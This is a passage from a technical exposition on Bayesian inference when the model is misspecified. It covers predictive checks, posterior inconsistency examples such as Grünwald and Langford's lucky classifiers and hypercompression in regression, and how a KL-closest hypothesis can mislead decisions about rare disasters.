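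Even an interval of the right width is an interval for $\theta^*$, which may not be what the analyst wants to know. Suppose that 99% of a sensor's readings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining 1% come from one with mean 100. If the analyst fits a normal model with known standard deviation 1, the KL-closest mean is 1. After 10,000 readings, the ordinary 95% interval extends only 0.02 on either side of the sample mean and contains 1 in about 16% of samples. An interval based on the sandwich covariance extends 0.2 on either side and contains 1 in about 95% of samples, but it almost never contains 0, the mean of the distribution that produces 99% of the readings.

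Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log score, whose penalty has no upper limit. A few readings that are nearly impossible under the model can therefore move $\theta^*$ a long way, and so can a small change to the tails of the assumed distribution. With Laplace errors, the posterior would concentrate around the median, about 0.013 on the same data.

Which answer is correct depends on what the large values are and what the estimate is for. If the readings are rainfall and the analyst is sizing a reservoir, the rare large values matter and the right target is the mean of 1. If the large values are instrument faults, the right target is 0. Collecting more readings cannot determine which target is right, and if the large values are faults, it only concentrates the posterior more tightly around 1.

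### Posterior predictive checks

Since the posterior probabilities give no warning of either error, the analyst has to compare the fitted model with the data, as a *posterior predictive check* does. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that summarizes a data set by one number, such as its standard deviation or its largest value.
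2. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
3. Simulate a data set of the same size as the real one from the hypothesis with that parameter value, and compute the statistic.
4. Repeat the previous two steps many times.
5. Find the fraction of simulated data sets whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. This fraction is the *posterior predictive p-value*, and a value near 0 or 1 suggests that the model does not fit.

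The procedure needs only a model that can simulate data, so an agent could apply it to its assumptions about how people choose.

In the example with standard deviation 3, a check on 100 observations exposes the fault if the statistic is the standard deviation. Nearly all the simulated data sets give values between 0.86 and 1.14, while the real value is about 3. A check that uses the mean can never expose the fault. The analyst used the real mean to fit the model, so the simulated means scatter symmetrically around it, and under a flat prior the p-value is one half whatever the data. In 1,000 tosses of the alternating coin, the number of heads also looks ordinary, but the tosses switch between heads and tails 999 times, against about 500 in the simulations.

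The p-value is also hard to interpret because the analyst uses the data twice, to fit the model and to check it. If the model is true, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster near one half, so a value of 0.1 may be much more surprising than it looks. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, correct for this with a double simulation. They simulate data sets under the prior and the model, compute the p-value for each, and see where the real p-value falls among the results. The correction makes p-values comparable between models, but it doesn't help if the statistic is poor. If the analyst checks the mean, for example, the simulated p-values are all near one half too.

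A *holdout predictive check* avoids using the data twice by fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. Suppose the model is fitted to 50 of the 100 observations and its predictions are compared with the mean of the other 50. The model predicts that the two means will differ by less than 0.39 in 95% of cases. The real difference exceeds this in 51% of samples, so the check detects the fault about half the time. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) states that holdout checks have the intended false-alarm rate under standard regularity conditions. They leave fewer observations for fitting, which can make faults harder to detect, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* cites experiments in which they detected more faults than the corrected versions of the ordinary check.

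### What a passed or failed check leaves open

Checks of this kind cannot detect some faults. Suppose that two correlated quantities have a joint normal distribution. A model in which the first causes the second can fit exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first, so comparing simulated with real observations cannot tell them apart. The two models give different predictions about what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities, but the data include no such changes.

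*Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) lists this among the failures of automated checks on statistical models coded by language models, along with the fact that a model can pass by predicting too wide a range. The checks caught only 80% of the programs that ignored real differences between groups, because pooling the groups sometimes widened the predictions enough to hide the fault. They also wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs, because the algorithm that computed the posterior had failed. That figure is a lower bound, since the test set left out kinds of model, such as Bayesian neural networks, for which the algorithm fails even when the model is correct.

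A failed check can therefore come from a bad model or a bad calculation. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about scientific simulators, and adds that passing a check is not enough to validate a model.

### A test that compares two posteriors

A model check can serve as a formal test only if we know how often it rejects a correct model. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) estimates rejection rates by running a predictive check at the 5% level on repeated data sets of 100, 200 and 500 observations. This is slow when each posterior takes hours to compute.

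Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, propose a test that does not require the analyst to choose a summary statistic or write down a rival model. An inverse problem is one of inferring causes from their measured effects, such as the structure of rock from the travel times of seismic waves. The test compares the ordinary posterior with a second distribution over the same parameter values. If $Q$ stands for any such distribution and $P$ for the prior, the ordinary posterior is the $Q$ that minimizes

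$$-\sum_i E_Q\big[\log h_\theta(x_i)\big] + D(Q\,\|\,P),$$

and the second, the *predictively oriented posterior*, minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log E_Q\big[h_\theta(x_i)\big] + D(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The two formulas differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. The first scores each hypothesis separately and averages the scores, while the second averages the hypotheses' forecasts and scores the result. If one hypothesis is true, no mixture can forecast better in the long run, and the two sets of predictions converge. If none is true, a mixture may forecast better than any single hypothesis, and in that case the second posterior stays spread out.

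For example, if the data are normal with standard deviation 3, the ordinary posterior concentrates on a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A mixture of such distributions, with means that vary around 0 with variance 8, has a total variance of 9 and matches the data exactly. But if the data have standard deviation 0.5, mixing can only make the forecast wider, so both posteriors settle on the same value and, with enough data, comparing them does not reveal the misspecification.

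Liu and colleagues measure the distance between the two predictive distributions at each observed input and average the squared distances. They then simulate new data sets from the model at the posterior mean and recompute both posteriors for each, to see how large this average would be if the model were correct. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the observed average exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

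They prove that the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows, but only for regressions that are linear in their parameters, and under a condition on the prior that excludes the normal distribution. The proof also assumes that the distance shrinks more slowly than the error in the parameter estimate, and they leave open when this holds.

In three small simulated regressions, the test rejected the model when the data came from a different process, such as a curve instead of the assumed straight line, and did not reject it when the model was correct. Wrong models became easier to detect as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000, because the distance fell under a correct model and stayed about the same under a wrong one. They became harder to detect as the number of parameters rose from 5 to 50, though the test still rejected the wrong model at 50. These comparisons do not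 establish how often the test would reject a correct model over many data sets.

Liu and colleagues compared the two posteriors by eye for seismic imaging because the repeated simulations required too much computation. They simulated 256 travel times between 16 sensors and estimated the wave speed in 441 grid cells. The two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the correct sensor locations, but differed visibly when it had the wrong ones. With the wrong locations, the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors but wider than the other posterior in the central region. The comparison takes only about twice as much computation as the ordinary analysis, but it gives no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't identify which part of the model is wrong, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

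## Cases where the posterior does not settle on the closest hypothesis

In some models with infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior never settles on the closest one, however much data arrives. Statisticians call such inference *inconsistent*. A bad prior can cause this even when the model includes the truth, and that case is not misspecification.

### Failures that come from the prior

Doob's 1949 theorem seems to rule out inconsistency when the model is correct. If a hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior and endless data are then drawn from it, the posterior concentrates on that hypothesis with probability one, under mild conditions. The proof follows the posterior probability of some fixed set of hypotheses as data arrive. Before each observation, the agent's expected value for the next posterior probability equals the current one. A sequence with this property is called a martingale,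 and a bounded martingale converges with probability one. The drawn hypothesis can be identified from the frequencies of outcomes in endless data, so the limit is one if that hypothesis is in the set and zero if it is not.

"With probability one" refers here to the prior. The theorem allows the posterior to fail on any set of hypotheses that has prior probability zero. If the model is a countable list and each member has positive probability, that set must be empty, so the posterior converges to the truth whichever member is true. In a model with a continuum of hypotheses, each one can have probability zero, and the theorem allows the posterior to fail on any number of them, provided that together they have prior probability zero.

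This gap causes no problem for a die with finitely many sides. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) shows that if a group of Bayesians have priors that all give some minimum probability to every reasonable region of possible chances, their posteriors all concentrate near the observed proportions. This happens for every sequence of throws, without even probability-zero exceptions.

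Bayes estimates can be inconsistent when the unknown is a whole distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, gave counterexamples for estimating a location, such as the centre of a set of measurements. They warned that even the Dirichlet prior, a common prior for unknown distributions, can give inconsistent estimates if analysts use it "too aggressively". Their companion paper, *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location* (1986), describes some of the settings as relatively natural.

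For example, suppose each measurement is an unknown centre plus an error, and the analyst assumes only that the errors are symmetric around zero. A Dirichlet prior starts from a guess at the shape of the error distribution. Each error simulated from this prior either repeats the size of an earlier one, with a plus or minus sign, or is a fresh draw from the guess. Measurements on a continuous scale almost never repeat, and around any candidate centre at most one pair of them will be mirror images. Nearly every error therefore counts as a fresh draw, so the likelihood of a centre is about what it would be if the guess were known to be right.

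Suppose the model assumes that errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, but the true errors all lie close to +3 or −3, half on each side of a true centre of 0. The Cauchy likelihood is then highest for centres near 2.83 and −2.83. After 20 measurements, ten on each side, each of these values is about 27,000 times as likely as the true centre. With two extra measurements on one side, the odds are more than 1,000 to 1 for the wrong value on that side over the other, so the posterior jumps between the two as the side with more measurements changes.

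The prior is at fault in this example. The model does include the truth, since the prior gives positive probability to error distributions that match the true frequencies as closely as one likes. If the analyst had guessed a normal curve, the posterior would have centred near the sample mean, which approaches 0. Doob's theorem still holds. A Dirichlet prior generates only discrete error distributions, so the continuous ones together have prior probability zero, and the theorem allows failure on all of them.

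The choice of prior can determine whether Bayes estimates are consistent. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman considered subjects with an infinite list of yes-or-no characteristics. Each subject's response is normal with variance 1, and its mean is an unknown function of the characteristics. Their prior is a mixture over infinitely many values of $k$, and for each $k$ it puts a standard normal prior on the functions that depend only on the first $k$ characteristics. The estimates are consistent for every function under this prior, but usually inconsistent if flat priors replace the normal ones.

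### Bad classifiers that fit by luck

When the model is false, the posterior can fail to settle on the closest hypothesis even if the prior strongly favours it. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford constructed a case where this happens for any prior probability of the closest hypothesis below one. Minimum description length (MDL), a method that picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest encoding of the data, fails on the same problem.

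The task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an endless list of features that are also 0 or 1. A *classifier* is a rule for making such predictions, and classifier number $j$ simply outputs feature number $j$. The following process generates each example:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label.
2. Make the example hard with a fixed probability, say 60%, and otherwise easy.
3. On an easy example, set features 1, 2, 3 and so on equal to the label. On a hard example, set each of them by its own fair coin toss.
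4. Set feature 0 equal to the label with probability 0.8, whether the example is easy or hard.

Classifier 0 is wrong on 20% of new examples. Each of the others is wrong on 30%, because it misclassifies half of the hard examples.

Bayes' rule needs probability distributions, so Grünwald and Langford assume that each classifier errs with the same unknown probability $\theta$ on every example, and they put a prior on $\theta$ as well. The resulting model is false. On an easy example the features from 1 onwards all agree and give the label away, which no single classifier can express. The KL-closest hypothesis is classifier 0 with $\theta=0.2$. A classifier with error rate $\mu$ has an expected log score of at least

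$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$$

per example, measured in bits. This quantity, the *binary entropy*, rises with $\mu$ up to one half, so the most accurate classifier also has the best log score.

In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. The probability that a given bad classifier gets all 600 right is $2^{-600}$. Because the list is infinite, some bad classifier will make no mistakes on the sample, and the first one typically appears around position $2^{600}$. Its log loss is almost zero because its estimated error rate is close to zero. Classifier 0 makes about 200 mistakes and has a log loss of about 722 bits.

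The lucky classifier is instead penalized by its low prior probability, and whether this penalty is enough to stop it depends on how fast the prior falls along the list. Grünwald and Langford's theorem requires a *heavy-tailed* prior, meaning that the penalty $-\log_2 P(c_k)$ for classifier $k$ grows no faster than $\log_2 k$ plus smaller terms. One example is a prior proportional to $1/(k(\ln k)^2)$. Under this prior, the lucky classifier's penalty is about 618 bits, which is less than 722. Even if classifier 0 started with a probability of one half, the posterior odds after 1,000 examples would be roughly $2^{100}$ to 1 against classifier 0.

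The lucky classifier soon makes mistakes on new hard examples. By then another classifier further down the list has a perfect record, and the posterior moves to that one. Nearly all the probability stays on bad classifiers forever, but the particular classifiers keep changing. Their KL divergences are always well above the minimum, unlike those of the rivals in the earlier example from Ramamoorthi and colleagues, which approached it.

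If the bad classifiers have error rate $\mu'$, a share $2\mu'$ of the examples is hard. The prior then penalizes the lucky classifier by about $2\mu'$ bits per example, while the best classifier loses $H(\mu)$ bits per example in log score. The posterior therefore favors the lucky classifier whenever $\mu'$ is below $H(\mu)/2$. When $\mu=0.2$, the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time and the one the posterior favors can be wrong up to about 36% of the time. This gap of 0.16 is the largest the construction gives. Bayesian prediction ordinarily uses a vote of all classifiers weighted by their posterior probabilities. To show that the vote can fail too, Grünwald and Langford make the features wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples, and the vote then does essentially as badly as the favored classifier.

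They also prove that the vote's long-run share of mistakes is at most $H(\mu)$. Whenever the vote is wrong, the Bayesian forecast gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss was at least one bit. The forecast is a weighted average that includes classifier 0, so its total log loss can exceed classifier 0's by at most a constant and small terms, and classifier 0's log loss averages $H(\mu)$ bits per label in the long run.

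| Error rate of the best classifier | Limit of the error rates that the construction reaches, $H(\mu)/2$ | Upper bound for Bayes, $H(\mu)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 23.4% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 72.2% |

The upper bound is informative when the best classifier is nearly perfect. When the best classifier has an error rate of 20%, the bound is useless because it is no lower than the 50% error rate of random guessing.

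A prior that falls faster weakens the result. If the prior falls like $k^{-d}$, the limit drops to $H(\mu)/(2d)$. With $d=2$ the argument works only if the best classifier errs on less than about 16% of examples. The heavier-tailed prior above violates a condition of one of the concentration theorems of Ramamoorthi and colleagues. The theorem requires that the prior leave only an exponentially small probability outside a set that can be covered by small balls whose number grows like a power of the sample size. Under the heavier-tailed prior, the classifiers beyond position $2^{600}$ still share about 0.1% of the probability.

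The data in this problem are sufficient to find the best classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove that a simple rule does so for every prior that gives each classifier a positive probability. The rule picks the classifier that minimizes

$$\text{share of mistakes in the sample}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln m}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. After the 1,000 examples above, classifier 0 scores about 0.26 and the lucky one about 0.47, so the rule chooses classifier 0. The second term bounds how far luck can have lowered a classifier's share of mistakes, given its prior. Bayes' rule instead weighs the prior against the log-likelihood under the assumption of a constant error rate, and this assumption makes a perfect record look like much stronger evidence than it is.

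A Bayesian might object that nobody would convert classifiers into hypotheses this way, and Grünwald and Langford partly agree. The conversion is standard for classifiers with real-valued outputs, but theirs output only 0 or 1. For decision trees, statisticians usually assume a separate error rate in each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the model much larger. Grünwald and Langford reply that analysts often know little about the process that generates the errors, so misspecification is hard to avoid. They also describe a variant in which classifier 0 is the best of all possible classifiers, always right on easy examples and wrong only on hard ones. The only false assumption is then that errors are equally likely on all examples, and the posterior still fails in the same way.

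### Linear regression with noise-free points

Analysts routinely make a similar assumption in linear regression, that the random errors have the same variance for all observations. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed by simulation that a similar failure can occur there. An analyst wants to predict an outcome $Y$ from a weighted sum of candidate variables, 50 in one experiment and 100 in another, without knowing how many of them matter. Under each hypothesis, $Y$ is a weighted sum of the first $p$ variables plus a normal error with variance $\sigma^2$. The priors are conventional, with a normal distribution for the weights, an inverse gamma for the variance, and a slowly decreasing distribution for $p$.

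Only the first four variables actually affect $Y$, each with a weight of 0.1. Grünwald and van Ommen generated two kinds of data. In the control data, the errors have variance 1/40 everywhere, as the model assumes. In the other data, each observation has a 50% chance of being exactly 0 in all the variables and $Y$. Otherwise it is an ordinary observation with error variance 1/20, so the average error variance is still 1/40.

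The KL-closest hypothesis is the same for both kinds of data. It has the four correct weights, so it makes the best possible predictions, and its variance of 1/40 equals their average squared error. From the argument two sections ago about errors of the wrong shape, we would expect the posterior to settle on it.

Grünwald and van Ommen measured the squared error of ordinary Bayes's predictions, the number of variables it selected, and how well it estimated its own squared error. Over 30 runs with the control data, it did well on all three, and raising the number of candidates from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. It did badly on all three with the false model. With 50 candidates, its squared error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis until the sample reached about 100 observations. As observations came in, the posterior moved to hypotheses with more and more variables.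 It was also overconfident, predicting a smaller squared error than the real one. With 100 candidates, these problems lasted much longer.

Removing the observations at zero improves the predictions of ordinary Bayes, even though those observations lie exactly on the function that the analyst is trying to learn. In a version of the experiment where the candidate variables are powers of a single input, Grünwald and van Ommen trained ordinary Bayes on 100 observations, about half of them at zero, and it fitted a curve that followed the noise. When they trained it only on the observations away from zero, it predicted very well.

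Since half the observations carry little information, a good method should need about twice as many observations as with the control data. SafeBayes, which uses the data to decide whether to lower the learning rate, came close to this standard. The failure doesn't depend on having to choose the number of variables, because it also occurred when the analyst used all 50 from the start and let the prior pull the weights towards zero. Common non-Bayesian methods for choosing variables, including several kinds of cross-validation, had severe problems with the same data.

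### How a mixture can beat every hypothesis

The posterior misses the closest hypothesis even though Bayesian forecasts have a general guarantee. When a Bayesian agent forecasts each observation from the previous ones, its expected total log score exceeds that of the KL-closest hypothesis by only a small amount, which in this regression grows like the logarithm of the sample size. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that this holds even if the model is completely wrong. For a single hypothesis with error variance $\sigma^2$ and expected squared error $R$, the expected log score is

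$$\frac{R}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so a single hypothesis with nearly the best log score must also have nearly the best squared error. Yet the Bayesian forecasts in the experiment had a good log score and a bad squared error.

This happens because a Bayesian forecast is a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can behave unlike any of them. In the regression, the hypotheses that the posterior favours each have a small error variance and many nonzero weights. When all the input variables are zero, the weights have no effect, so these hypotheses all forecast a value near 0 and the mixture is very narrow. For other inputs their forecasts differ, which widens the mixture. The mixture's variance therefore changes with the input, as the true distribution's does, though no single hypothesis can have a variance that changes in this way.

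Some illustrative numbers show how this can help. Suppose the mixture has a variance of 1/400 at the zero points and 1/40 elsewhere, and that its squared error away from zero is 1/10, twice the closest hypothesis's 1/20. The average log scores, which can be negative because a probability density can exceed one, are as follows.

| Forecast | At the zero points | At the other points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
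| Closest single hypothesis | −0.93 | 0.07 | −0.43 |
| Mixture | −2.08 | 1.07 | −0.50 |

The mixture has a better average log score than the closest hypothesis, because it gains more at the zero points than it loses through its bad predictions elsewhere. Bayesian updating depends on the log score of the whole mixture, so nothing pushes the posterior toward the closest hypothesis while the mixture scores better. Ordinary Bayes is therefore the better choice here for someone who only wants good probability forecasts, as in data compression, but not for someone who wants the right function.

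Grünwald and van Ommen call it *hypercompression* when the Bayesian forecasts get a better log score than the closest hypothesis, because a better log score means the data can be encoded in fewer bits. An agent that believes its model should be very surprised by a large lead. If one draws a hypothesis from the prior and data from that hypothesis, the probability that the forecasts beat the drawn hypothesis by a total of $K$ or more is at most $e^{-K}$. In one run of the experiment, the forecasts were so far ahead of the closest hypothesis after about 90 observations that a lead of that size had a probability below $e^{-30}$ under the model, or about one in ten trillion. An analyst could not run exactly this comparison on real data, because identifying the closest hypothesis requires knowing the true distribution.

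Hypercompression cannot persist in a convex model, because the Bayesian forecast is a mixture of members and therefore a member itself, so on average it cannot predict better than the closest member. But for regression with normal errors, a convex model would have to allow any mixture of normal distributions as the error distribution at each input, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. In classification, making the model convex would restore concentration on the KL-closest hypothesis, but the enlarged model could have a different closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford note that this hypothesis may classify worse than the best classifier in the original list.

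A model can fit badly and still have a posterior that settles on the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification benign if no mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than the closest single hypothesis. In that case, under weak conditions, any learning rate below 1 is enough for the posterior to concentrate near that hypothesis. They do not know whether a posterior can fail to concentrate near the closest hypothesis without hypercompression.

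### How far the regression result reaches

With 50 or 100 variables, ordinary Bayes eventually recovers. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2013 theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker that guarantees this whenever finitely many small balls can cover the model. The theorem does not apply if the list of variables is infinite, although the posterior would still concentrate on the truth in that case if the model were correct. Because recovery took longer with 100 variables than with 50, Grünwald and van Ommen expect that with infinitely many it would never come, but they could not simulate that case and did not prove their claim. They did show that a false model can delay recovery far beyond the sample size that a correct model would need.

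The failure was the same with a uniform prior on the number of variables and with different distributions of the inputs. It persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points were only close to zero. Two changes to the prior did help when the analyst averaged over models of different sizes. One was a prior from the regression literature, due to Adrian Raftery and colleagues, that adapts to the size of the model. It worked well until Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of easy points, and then Bayes failed dramatically again. The other was to fix the error variance at a value well above 1/40. Mixing normal forecasts only widens them, so the forecasts at zero could no longer become very narrow.

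The most direct repair is to replace the false assumption. A plot of the data would show half the observations at exactly zero, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree that an analyst who looked would probably choose a different model. A model that let the error variance depend on the inputs could represent the true distribution, and the mixture would then have no lasting advantage. This repair is easy in an artificial example with a single obvious fault, but harder when the variance changes in some unknown way with dozens of variables. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open whether bad misspecification occurs unnoticed in real data. They knew of one experiment on real data sets, a 2013 master's thesis that used a hybrid of their methods, and ordinary Bayes did somewhat better than the hybrid on most of them. They do not count this as a test of SafeBayes, because the hybrid also did worse than SafeBayes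 on their own simulated data.

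## Good predictions and bad decisions from the same hypothesis

An agent whose posterior has settled on one hypothesis chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under that hypothesis. The log score that led the posterior to that hypothesis does not depend on payoffs. A hypothesis can therefore predict better than its rivals overall and still be wrong about the one event that matters for the decision.

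### A rare disaster

Suppose that the true probabilities are 1% for a disaster and 50% for a harmless event each day, and that the two occur independently. The agent considers two hypotheses with equal priors. It can take an action that gives a reward of 1 on a day without a disaster and −500 on a day with one, or do nothing and get 0.

| | Chance of disaster | Chance of harmless event | KL divergence from the truth | Expected payoff of acting |
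|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1% | 50% | 0 | −4.0 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0141 | +0.5 |
| Hypothesis B | 1% | 60% | 0.0204 | −4.0 |

A is closer to the truth in KL divergence. After 2,000 days with 20 disasters and 1,000 harmless events, the odds are about 300,000 to 1 in its favour, though they vary a lot between samples and B is still ahead in about 18% of them. An agent that believes A expects to gain 0.5 a day by acting, but it loses 4 a day on average.

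The agent does nothing at first because the average of +0.5 and −4 is negative. It begins to act when the posterior probability of B falls below about 11%. This has happened in about 78% of samples after 2,000 days and in about 98% after 10,000, so more data makes the bad decision more likely.

If the true chance of an event is a small number $p$ and a hypothesis puts it at $p/k$, the KL divergence from this error is about

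$$p\left(\ln k - 1 + \tfrac1k\right).$$

The divergence is proportional to $p$, so errors about rare events lower the log score only slightly. Suppose the disaster had a chance of 1 in 10,000, the hypothesis assigned it 1 in 100,000, and the damage were 50,000. The expected payoffs would be the same as before, +0.5 under the hypothesis and −4 in truth. But the divergence would be 0.00014, about the same as for a hypothesis that gives a fair coin a 50.8% chance of heads.

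A is better than B for some purposes, such as evaluating a bet that pays 1 if the harmless event happens and −1.2 if it doesn't. A gives the correct expected payoff of −0.1, and B gives +0.12. The example is artificial, since an analyst could add a hypothesis with the right chances for both events. But real models often have a few parameters that must fit many features of the data at once, and the posterior then favours the values that fit the common features well.

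### How much a small divergence can cost

KL divergence does limit the loss. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $q$ the hypothesis, and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The *total variation distance* between $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The expected payoff of any action under $q$ differs from its true value by at most $R$ times this distance, which is at most $\sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality.

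Now compare the truly best action $a^*$ with the action $a_q$ that looks best under $q$. In the worst case, $q$ undervalues $a^*$ by the maximum amount and overvalues $a_q$ by the maximum amount. Adding the two errors gives a bound on the *regret*, the expected payoff that the agent gives up by not choosing $a^*$:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;R\sqrt{2\,D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

In the disaster example $R$ is 501, so the bound on A's regret is $501\times\sqrt{2\times0.0141}\approx 84$, while the actual regret is 4. The bound is loose mainly because Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events. A's total variation distance from the truth is 0.009, but the upper limit from the inequality is 0.084. B is wrong about an event with probability one half, and its distance is 0.1, close to the upper limit of 0.101. The bound on B's regret is therefore 101, higher than A's, although B leads to the right action. For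 the bound to guarantee a regret below 1 in this example, the KL divergence would have to be below about 0.000002.

The bound is informative only if payoffs are limited, because a disaster that could do unlimited damage would make $R$ infinite. The divergence must also be measured over the situations in which the agent acts. If all the data come from summer and disasters happen only in winter, a hypothesis that leaves out disasters can have zero divergence on the data.

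Both requirements reappear when an agent makes many decisions in a row. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem for an agent that predicts the next state of its environment from the current state and its action. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the agent's hypothesis predicts, $R_{\max}$ the largest absolute reward in one step, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Then

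$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_M}+2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_M$ bounds the average KL divergence of the hypothesis from the true environment over the situations that occurred during data collection, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds how far $\pi$ differs from the policy that collected the data. The agent can keep $\varepsilon_\pi$ small only by behaving much as it did before, but as Wei and colleagues point out, the usual goal is to improve on the old policy quickly. The first term of the bound can also be large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\varepsilon_M$ of 0.0001, it is 140, but no policy can earn a total discounted reward of more than 100.

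A more precise approach measures how badly one action could turn out if the hypothesis were slightly wrong. Jewson notes that Watson and Holmes studied the robustness of decisions to misspecification in 2016. One such calculation finds the action's lowest expected payoff over all distributions within a chosen KL divergence of the hypothesis. In the disaster example, a divergence of 0.0141 from A gives −4, which happens to be the true expected payoff. The expected payoff of acting falls to zero when the chance of disaster is only 0.2%, a divergence of about 0.0004 from A. An agent would need about 2,600 days of data for the expected log odds between that distribution and A to reach 1. The calculation therefore shows that the action is fragile, but the analyst still has to decide how large a divergence to allow.

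### Searching over many actions

Having more actions to choose from makes the problem worse, because the agent picks the action that looks best, and an action can look best because the hypothesis overrates it. Suppose that 1,000 actions are all actually worth 0, and that the hypothesis gets each value wrong by an independent random amount with standard deviation 1. The action that looks best will then appear to be worth about 3.2 on average, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten actions.

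The errors in a hypothesis also inflate the value of some actions more than others. Among actions whose payoffs lie in a given range, the most overrated is the one that pays the maximum on every outcome the hypothesis makes too probable and the minimum on every outcome it makes too improbable. For A and payoffs between −500 and 1, that is the action in the example, which pays 1 without a disaster and −500 with one. If the agent could repeat the action up to 100 times a day, it would use all 100, because each repetition adds 0.5 to its expected payoff under A. It would then lose about 400 a day on average.

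Reinforcement learning agents that plan with learned predictions face the same risk. According to *Mismatched No More* (2021), an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate predictor is wrong. The paper's method trains a classifier to tell real transitions between states from predicted ones, and changes the agent's policy to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic.

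### Decisions for which the closest hypothesis is good enough

Grünwald and van Ommen observe that the KL-closest hypothesis is often not interesting in itself, but that for some models it is also the best choice for another purpose, which they call an *associated task*. In linear regression with normal errors, that task is predicting outcomes with the smallest squared error, as the previous section's formula for the expected log score implies. If the analyst also estimates the error variance, the variance that minimizes the same formula is the expected squared error. The hypothesis then gives the correct average size of its own squared errors, a property Grünwald and van Ommen call *reliability*.

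More generally, in many common models, including the normal, Poisson and exponential distributions, the log-likelihood depends on the data only through a few summary quantities, such as $x$ and $x^2$ for a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. Under the KL-closest hypothesis, each of these quantities has its true expected value. Any payoff that is a weighted sum of them plus a constant therefore has the correct expected value, even if the model is false. For example, suppose disasters come in clusters, but the model treats days as independent, with the chance of disaster as a free parameter. The closest hypothesis still has the right long-run chance of 1%, so it gives the correct expected payoff for the action in the disaster example. It would give the wrong expected payoff for a contract that paid only after two disasters in a row.

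This guarantee does not cover decisions that depend on extreme values. Suppose a forecast of a river's height is exactly right on 99% of days, and on the rest is wrong by 10 metres, too high or too low equally often. The errors have variance 1, and the KL-closest normal distribution has the correct mean and variance. Under that distribution, the chance that the river rises more than 5 metres above the forecast is about 3 in 10 million. The true chance is 1 in 200. An engineer could safely use this hypothesis to estimate the river's average height, but not to decide how high to build a flood wall.

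Even for an associated task, the posterior has to concentrate on the closest hypothesis for the decisions to be good. In the regression experiment of the previous section it did not, and the squared error was poor although the log score was good.

### Choosing a hypothesis by the decisions it leads to

When the KL-closest hypothesis is unsuitable, the agent can use the data to judge decisions directly. In the disaster example, it could compute the reward the action would have given on each of the past 2,000 days. With 20 disasters, the average is −4. The average would be positive only with three or fewer disasters, which happens in about three samples in a million.

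Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of turning data into a decision:

- *Estimate-then-optimize* fits the hypothesis with the highest likelihood and takes the best action under it. In large samples it settles on the KL-closest hypothesis, as a Bayesian agent does when its posterior concentrates.
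- *Integrated estimation-optimization* finds the best action under each hypothesis and picks the hypothesis whose action would have cost least on the past data.
- *Sample average approximation* uses no hypotheses and takes whichever action would have cost least on the past data.

In one of their test problems, a newsvendor must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Suppose each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 99, so the best order is the 99th percentile of demand. Suppose also that the model assumes normal demand with a standard deviation of 100 and an unknown mean, but demand really follows an exponential distribution with mean 100, which has a long upper tail.

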